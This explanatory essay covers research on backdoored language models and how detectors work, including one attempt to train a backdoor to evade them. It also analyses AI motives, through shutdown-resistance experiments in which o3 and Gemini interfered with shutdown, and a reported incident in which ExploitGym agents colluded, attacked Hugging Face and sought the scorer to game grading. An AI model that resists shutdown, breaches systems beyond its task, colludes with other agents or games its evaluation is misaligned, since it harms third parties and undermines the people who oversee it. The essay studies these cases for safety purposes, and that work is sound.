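Anthropic, where Hubinger's team worked, describes these models as having a dangerous hidden goal. But even when the cue was present, the model that put flaws into code answered questions on other subjects normally. If the model had a general aim of harming users, its answers there should have been harmful too. The policy-level description "it puts flaws into code when the cue is present" predicts this model's behavior better. Nobody could have inferred either description from tests without the cue.

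*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes removing such behaviour as a still unsolved problem. It is the final report of a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2019. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Reese and colleagues also found that networks often develop "natural" trojans with no attacker involved. For instance, a network may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows had grass in them. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. So even if a company trusts everyone who worked on its model, the model may still have hidden triggers.

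### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even the cleverest tester cannot always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a network for approving loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest contractor could keep a secret key for altering any application very slightly so that the network approves it.

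The first result covers a bank that can choose any inputs but sees only the network's answers. Any network can be given a backdoor that makes it infeasible, without the key, to find even one input where the backdoored network and the original differ. Even someone who has seen altered applications can't produce a new one without the key. "Infeasible" here means that no algorithm could do it in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which also protect software updates and online payments.

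TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that an engineer who studied the architecture of a network with this first kind of backdoor could tell that someone had tampered with it.

The second result is stronger but narrower. Even a bank that has the training data and the full description of the network, including every weight, has no feasible way to tell whether the network is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, not for language models. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data. Researchers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

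Evidence from inside these networks could in principle separate B from C, but it is not practical to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the contractor trained the network honestly, although this is difficult when the client also relies on the contractor's expertise. A client could also add random noise to each input before giving it to the network, but this works only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations will be.

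*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers can't get this kind of protection if they work only through the labels on training examples, as they do in much of the research on language models. The training procedure must learn the rule for recognizing triggers from those labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

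But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone who has just received a model has none. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule after an incident has produced such examples. It doesn't help detect that a backdoor exists.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Many rare failures are less abrupt than a backdoor. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be.

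Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate this factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and use it to extrapolate to larger n.

Suppose that Q is one in a million for the top hundredth of the test queries and one in 10,000 for the top thousandth:

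| Queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

Each step multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. We should therefore expect one query among 100,000 to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even if the testers never saw it.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, that share fell to 72 percent. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for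 a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions as its standing instructions varied. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when none of the instructions in the test had made the unwanted answer the likelier one, which is when a forecast is most useful. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

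The method also assumes that deployment queries differ from test queries only in number. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are often representative of future ones, but they note that adversaries adapt and people find new uses for models. They didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when queries change in these ways.

B and C have the same elicitation probabilities on queries without the trigger, so a forecast based on those queries is the same for both and cannot reveal a backdoor. The method works when the probability of failure rises gradually from one query to the next, but a trigger can raise it from almost zero to almost one in a single step.

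### Probes for a trigger in use

Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of the planted behaviour inside Hubinger's models. They recorded a model's activations at the end of two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far the model's activations lay along it. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code.

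This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the behaviour had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing would give 50 percent. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag the behaviour before the model wrote anything. In a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

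Anthropic's other checks weaken the case that the probe had found the model's knowledge that it was about to do something bad. Probes built from a true and a false answer to a plain factual question reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. Whether the model was about to misbehave affected its activations so strongly that even some random directions detected it.

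Anthropic suspects this effect may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the behaviour, and leaves open whether deception that arose naturally in training would be as easy to detect. A forum comment on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives some reason to doubt that it would, citing second-hand a finding that simple probes don't generalize to deception that nobody intended.

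Even on planted backdoors, probes work better for some types than others. Reese and colleagues trained probes on labelled examples with and without the trigger, and the average AUROC was 99.8 percent for one type of backdoor and 86.5 percent for another. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing others could suppress it. A probe can therefore detect a trigger without showing what controls the behaviour, a weakness shared by the probes for the Sokoban player's path.

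A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a company sets a probe's threshold so that it catches 99 percent of triggers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other queries. If ten of the company's ten million daily queries contain a trigger, the probe will flag nearly all ten, along with about 100,000 harmless queries. The company would need a second check to tell them apart.

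More importantly, a probe of this kind can flag a trigger only after someone has sent it. It is useful for monitoring a model in use, but an auditor who has only trigger-free prompts needs a different method.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Auditors have tried several ways to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Reese and colleagues report that looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast but much less effective on large, complex networks. Inferring a likely trigger from a network's behaviour was probably the programme's most successful approach, but it took far more computing. They consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea.

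In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner looks for three signals and that Microsoft describes its false-positive rate as low. Blake Bullwinkel, one of the Microsoft researchers, and his co-authors published a scanner that year. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that this scanner depends on the model having memorized some of the data used to plant the backdoor. They found only weak signs of such memorization in a backdoor of their own.

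Their own method, from September 2026, compares the suspect model with a second model:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean.
2. Train it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ on each one.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the planted behaviour. The difference between the public model and the one it imitates should then be small for most prompts and large for the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found that it was also large for prompts that merely resembled the trigger.

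In one of their test models, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that didn't know about any backdoor. Prompts that were simply about Harry Potter scored about 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 2.7 above it. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could therefore get a good idea of the trigger without activating the backdoor.

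This does not contradict the argument about B and C, which assumed only that their outputs are the same. A backdoored model can give an ordinary answer to a harmless question about Harry Potter while its activations already differ from a clean model's. The activations can then help distinguish the two models, even though the output has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so favors neither.

The method has no single false-positive rate, because it ranks prompts instead of declaring a model clean or backdoored. An auditor who read the top 5 percent would have to read about 26 groups, even if the model were clean. The results were also weaker for some kinds of hidden behaviour. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. They also don't expect ordinary prompts to reveal a trigger that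 is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. The researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they assumed any large collection would contain some. The method ranked the right group first for a model that cheats on coding tasks, but that model's recent training had been almost entirely about graded tasks. That ranking might therefore reflect the subject of the training rather than a disposition to cheat.

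Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In the most extreme case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13 percent of triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, though they tested this on only one backdoor. The conclusion also depends on what the attacker needs, because a backdoor that works one time in eight is still useful to someone who can keep trying.

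All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

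## Attributing motives to AI agents after shutdown tests and the Hugging Face breach

When an AI system does something harmful, the right fix depends on why the system did it. Suppose an agent disables the program that was about to shut it down. If it did so to survive, its makers should worry about every situation in which someone might replace it. If it was trying to finish its work and misjudged which instruction took priority, clearer instructions may be enough.

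### Interference with a shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) that language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown. The models worked through a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Telling the models in advance to allow a shutdown, in increasingly emphatic words, reduced the interference but did not end it.

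In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's written reasoning, rewrote the instructions and measured what changed. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Immediate compliance (%) |
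|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, with no advance notice | 7 |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84 |
| Instructions put the shutdown above everything else | 100 |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100 |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task | 100 |

The 7 percent looks worse than it is because this stricter measure also counts a model that submits its answers early or saves its work, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The rewritten instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

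A model that wanted to survive should also resist shutdown after finishing its task, and Gemini did not. But a model that only wanted to finish the maths would comply at that point too, so the last row can't distinguish that goal from confusion about the instructions. The third row can, because a model set on finishing the maths should interfere even when clearly told not to. Gemini's behaviour better fits the goal of doing what the user most wants, combined with uncertainty about what that is. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or save its progress.

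The same clarified instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was better evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own agenda. They did not claim that their wording would work in every setting, and they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. The 1,000 compliant runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, by the same calculation used for backdoor tests that find no failures.

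The threat of replacement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini may not have treated it as real. In a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, its output raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was the real puzzle. Asking the model whether it wants to survive would not establish its motive either, because models' stated preferences largely failed to predict how hard they worked.

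Ambiguity may be too generous an explanation for the second row. Someone told before an exam to hand over their pen if asked does not usually hide it. In 16 percent of runs, Gemini did not immediately comply with a similar instruction, though in some of those runs it only looked around.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later published a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Google DeepMind's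 team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the instructions the team had written itself.

One of Palisade's researchers has since said that both sides attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks, not to a general wish to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. These experiments were not designed to provide the evidence needed for the second claim.

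People still disagree about whether a drive to complete tasks should reassure anyone. Many different goals give a system the same reason to stay switched on, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the models had followed this reasoning and complied in the end only because they currently care more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that recognizing that a shutdown would prevent the current task is different from having a trained tendency to preserve oneself whenever possible. He thought the recognition was enough to explain the results. The critic answered that this recognition becomes a general tendency toward self-preservation as systems think harder about more tasks.

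Both accounts predict the same figures in the table. Their predictions would differ for a model that had acquired a goal in training and had no instruction to pursue it. If such a model interfered with a shutdown it had been clearly told to allow, confusion between two instructions could not explain the interference.

### Motives in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning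 and collaboration* (2026). The report judged that the agents' main motive was to understand the program that would score them, and that stealing answers seemed to matter less.

The best evidence for this is that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of starting to communicate, but didn't submit it. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so they could have had perfect scores at once. If we assume that the agents wanted a passing score and held this false belief, we can explain why they kept looking for information about the scorer when they already had the answers.

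METR also used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 were classified as interested in both. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the system chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records for reasons other than finding a solution.

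These percentages are less reliable than the evidence about the flags. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the classifications, also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its choice.

Some of what the agents did fits neither motive well. When the attack began, 533 agents were active, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused, unless it thought that score was already lost. Several did think so, because they believed that seeing the flag had disqualified them.

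The policy-level description that these agents join whatever the other agents are doing explains much of this. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which other models acted to preserve one another. The study's researchers thought this might come from imitating human behaviour or from an aversion to harming other agents.

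Each description makes a different prediction about the next incident:

| Description | Where to expect the next incident | What should help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents want to understand the scorer | Any system that might hold information about grading | Explaining the grading and removing impossible tasks |
| They want to steal answers | Wherever someone stores solutions | Securing the solutions |
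| They join what other agents are doing | Wherever agents can communicate, graded or not | Keeping agents apart |

Researchers could test these predictions by telling some agents exactly how the scorer works, giving others the solutions, and isolating a third group. But about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and METR could not query it. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not test how the agents would have behaved under other conditions.

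Telling the agents that only the flag counted would probably have removed their main reason to attack Hugging Face, because they could then have cheated on every task without leaving the test. Understanding the scorer and stealing answers are both ways to get a passing score. If a passing score is the underlying goal, we should expect agents to look for another way to get it whenever someone blocks one.

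Unclear instructions explain this case less well than Gemini's behaviour. The tasks told the agents to use only the specified flaw. In the records METR sampled, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. A few agents hesitated on ethical grounds, and one decided not to take part.

### The warning from ape language research

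In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had argued a year earlier that researchers were too quick to find "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, in AI systems. They compared this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who lived with the animals collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs, and that Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs, was begging for an orange.

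Summerfield's team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticizes research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study of models playing chess against a strong program counted surprising moves as attempts to hack the game, though they might have been bad moves. The team accepts that o3 tried to cheat in that study, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games. The team regards the intentional stance as a source of error in such research, since people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that behaves a little like a person.

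They compare the shutdown tests to a case in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert, also learns that another is better, and alternates between the two. They think this conflict has the same form as that of a model with instructions both to finish its problems at all costs and to shut down, though nobody would call the dessert model a threat to humanity. The comparison helps explain the behaviour but is much less useful for judging the danger, because a model that can't tell which of two instructions matters more may do real harm when one of them is an instruction to stop.

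A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers agreed that anyone estimating how often a model misbehaves needs good controls. But he thought a single example could be enough to refute a claim that a model always follows its rules. That is right, but a single example doesn't establish a motive. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and we need to see whether it happens again before predicting the next call.

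The same researcher was less sympathetic to the complaint about mental language. Summerfield's team had compared a language model to an actor, because we learn nothing about an actor's own desires when he betrays friends on stage. He replied that users mostly meet one character, the default assistant, and need to predict that character's beliefs and desires. Another reply was that nobody can define deception without mental language, because a deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield's team asks for evidence that the system represents the truth accurately while it misleads, so the two sides seem closer on this point than they sound.

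The shutdown experiments now include the kind of controls the team wanted. METR counted how often motives appeared but had no control condition. However, nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, so the complaint about contrived scenarios applies less to that case, although the impossible tasks did pressure the agents to cheat.

Researchers have also made the opposite mistake with animals. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are?* describes how psychologists trying to be rigorous avoided explaining animal behaviour by mental states. Later work found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. The neurobiologist Gilestro calls a related habit the "mimicry trap": people concede that a machine or an animal has done something that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, then dismiss it as imitation. If "it is only following a pattern"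 fits any behaviour, it predicts no better than a goal that can be stretched to fit any behaviour.

### Must capable systems maximize utility?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that every sufficiently capable system must act as an expected-utility maximizer. If they are right, we could rely on goal-level models of future systems with more confidence. They argue that an agent that can't be represented as a maximizer will sometimes end up with less of something it cares about and gain nothing in return. They expect capable agents to avoid such losses, and therefore to act as maximizers. They also expect these agents to tend to resist shutdown, because a system that is switched off can do little for its goal.

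Critics object that the theorems cited for the first step do not establish it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, holds that an agent's preferences can be represented by expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
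3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

The theorem is not about avoidable losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. "Dutch book" arguments involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

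There are separate arguments that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Lisbon at 50,000 euros and a job in Oslo, and a difference of 1,000 euros wouldn't settle it. They might turn down Lisbon for Oslo, then give up Oslo for the Lisbon job at 49,000, losing 1,000 euros for nothing. But they can avoid this without being maximizers if they never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers, this rule never requires them to act against a preference.

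A possible answer is that incomplete preferences have other disadvantages. Imagine an agent that judges outcomes on two measures and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. It will receive one of two equally likely offers. One adds 3 to the first measure and subtracts 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent would refuse either offer. If it committed in advance to accept whichever came, it would expect to gain 1 on each measure. It would then be acting as if it maximized their sum. This gives some agents a reason to become more like maximizers, but only if they can foresee their choices and commit to them in advance.

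Training might also remove wasteful behaviour, but the pressure to do so is strongest in situations that are common in training, and the Go program KataGo remained easy to exploit long after it had become superhuman. Even if someone proved that capable systems maximize something, it would not follow that they resist shutdown, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

The critic in the shutdown discussion had a better argument that doesn't depend on a theorem. A system that ignored useful intermediate steps would do badly at almost any long task, so we should expect capable systems to consider staying switched on when that would help. This seems right, but we can't infer from it how much weight a system will give to staying on against a clear instruction to stop.

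### Matching the remedy to the description

If agents have learned a wrong goal, their developers should change the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. For the Hugging Face agents, investigators would need to look for training tasks that rewarded a passing score regardless of how the agent got it. Developers should then test the retrained agents on kinds of cheating that the new training left out, since the agents might have learned to avoid only the kinds it covered.

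If the problem is ambiguity, rewriting the instructions takes little effort and is easy to test. But an instruction covers only the conflicts its author foresaw, so one that gives priority to shutdown would not stop a model from doing something else unwanted that also helps with its task.

A developer who has located the mechanism can edit it, as researchers did when they strengthened the Sokoban network's path-building weights. Neither the shutdown experiments nor METR's investigation located such a mechanism, because both relied on behaviour and written reasoning. Developers also need to test an edit in harder situations, where changes to the Sokoban player's path often failed.

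If the behaviour might depend on a rare trigger, developers have to search for the conditions that produce it. In the ExploitGym tests, impossible tasks worked somewhat like a trigger. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Removing those tasks would reduce cheating in the tests, but the same agents might still cheat when a customer gives them an impossible job. If failures differ from run to run, as studies of error-incoherence found on long tasks, checking each result may help more than any of these remedies.

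### Which mistake costs more

Developers can waste a lot of work if they attribute a goal to a model that doesn't have it. If Gemini interfered because its instructions conflicted, training it not to value survival would leave the conflict in place. False alarms also make later warnings less credible, as Summerfield and colleagues argue. But a developer that overlooks a real goal may fix one incident after another while its agents keep finding new ways to reach the same result.

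Let p be the probability that the goal is present, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of acting on it when it is absent. Acting is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If missing the goal would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of the goal exceeds 1 percent. Summerfield's team warns against letting high stakes lower the standard of evidence. The formula is consistent with that warning as long as people estimate p from the evidence alone and use the stakes only to decide how to act. For example, someone can think it unlikely that a model wants to survive and still take precautions in case it does.

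A system can do serious damage without a sinister motive. The agents in the Hugging Face breach seem mostly to have wanted to pass a test, but Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the breach, calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Developers can take some precautions before they know why an agent resisted shutdown. Putting the shutdown control out of the agent's reach protects against a wish to survive, a drive to finish the task and a misread instruction. Retraining is harder to justify without knowing the cause, because the developer has to choose which behaviour to reward.
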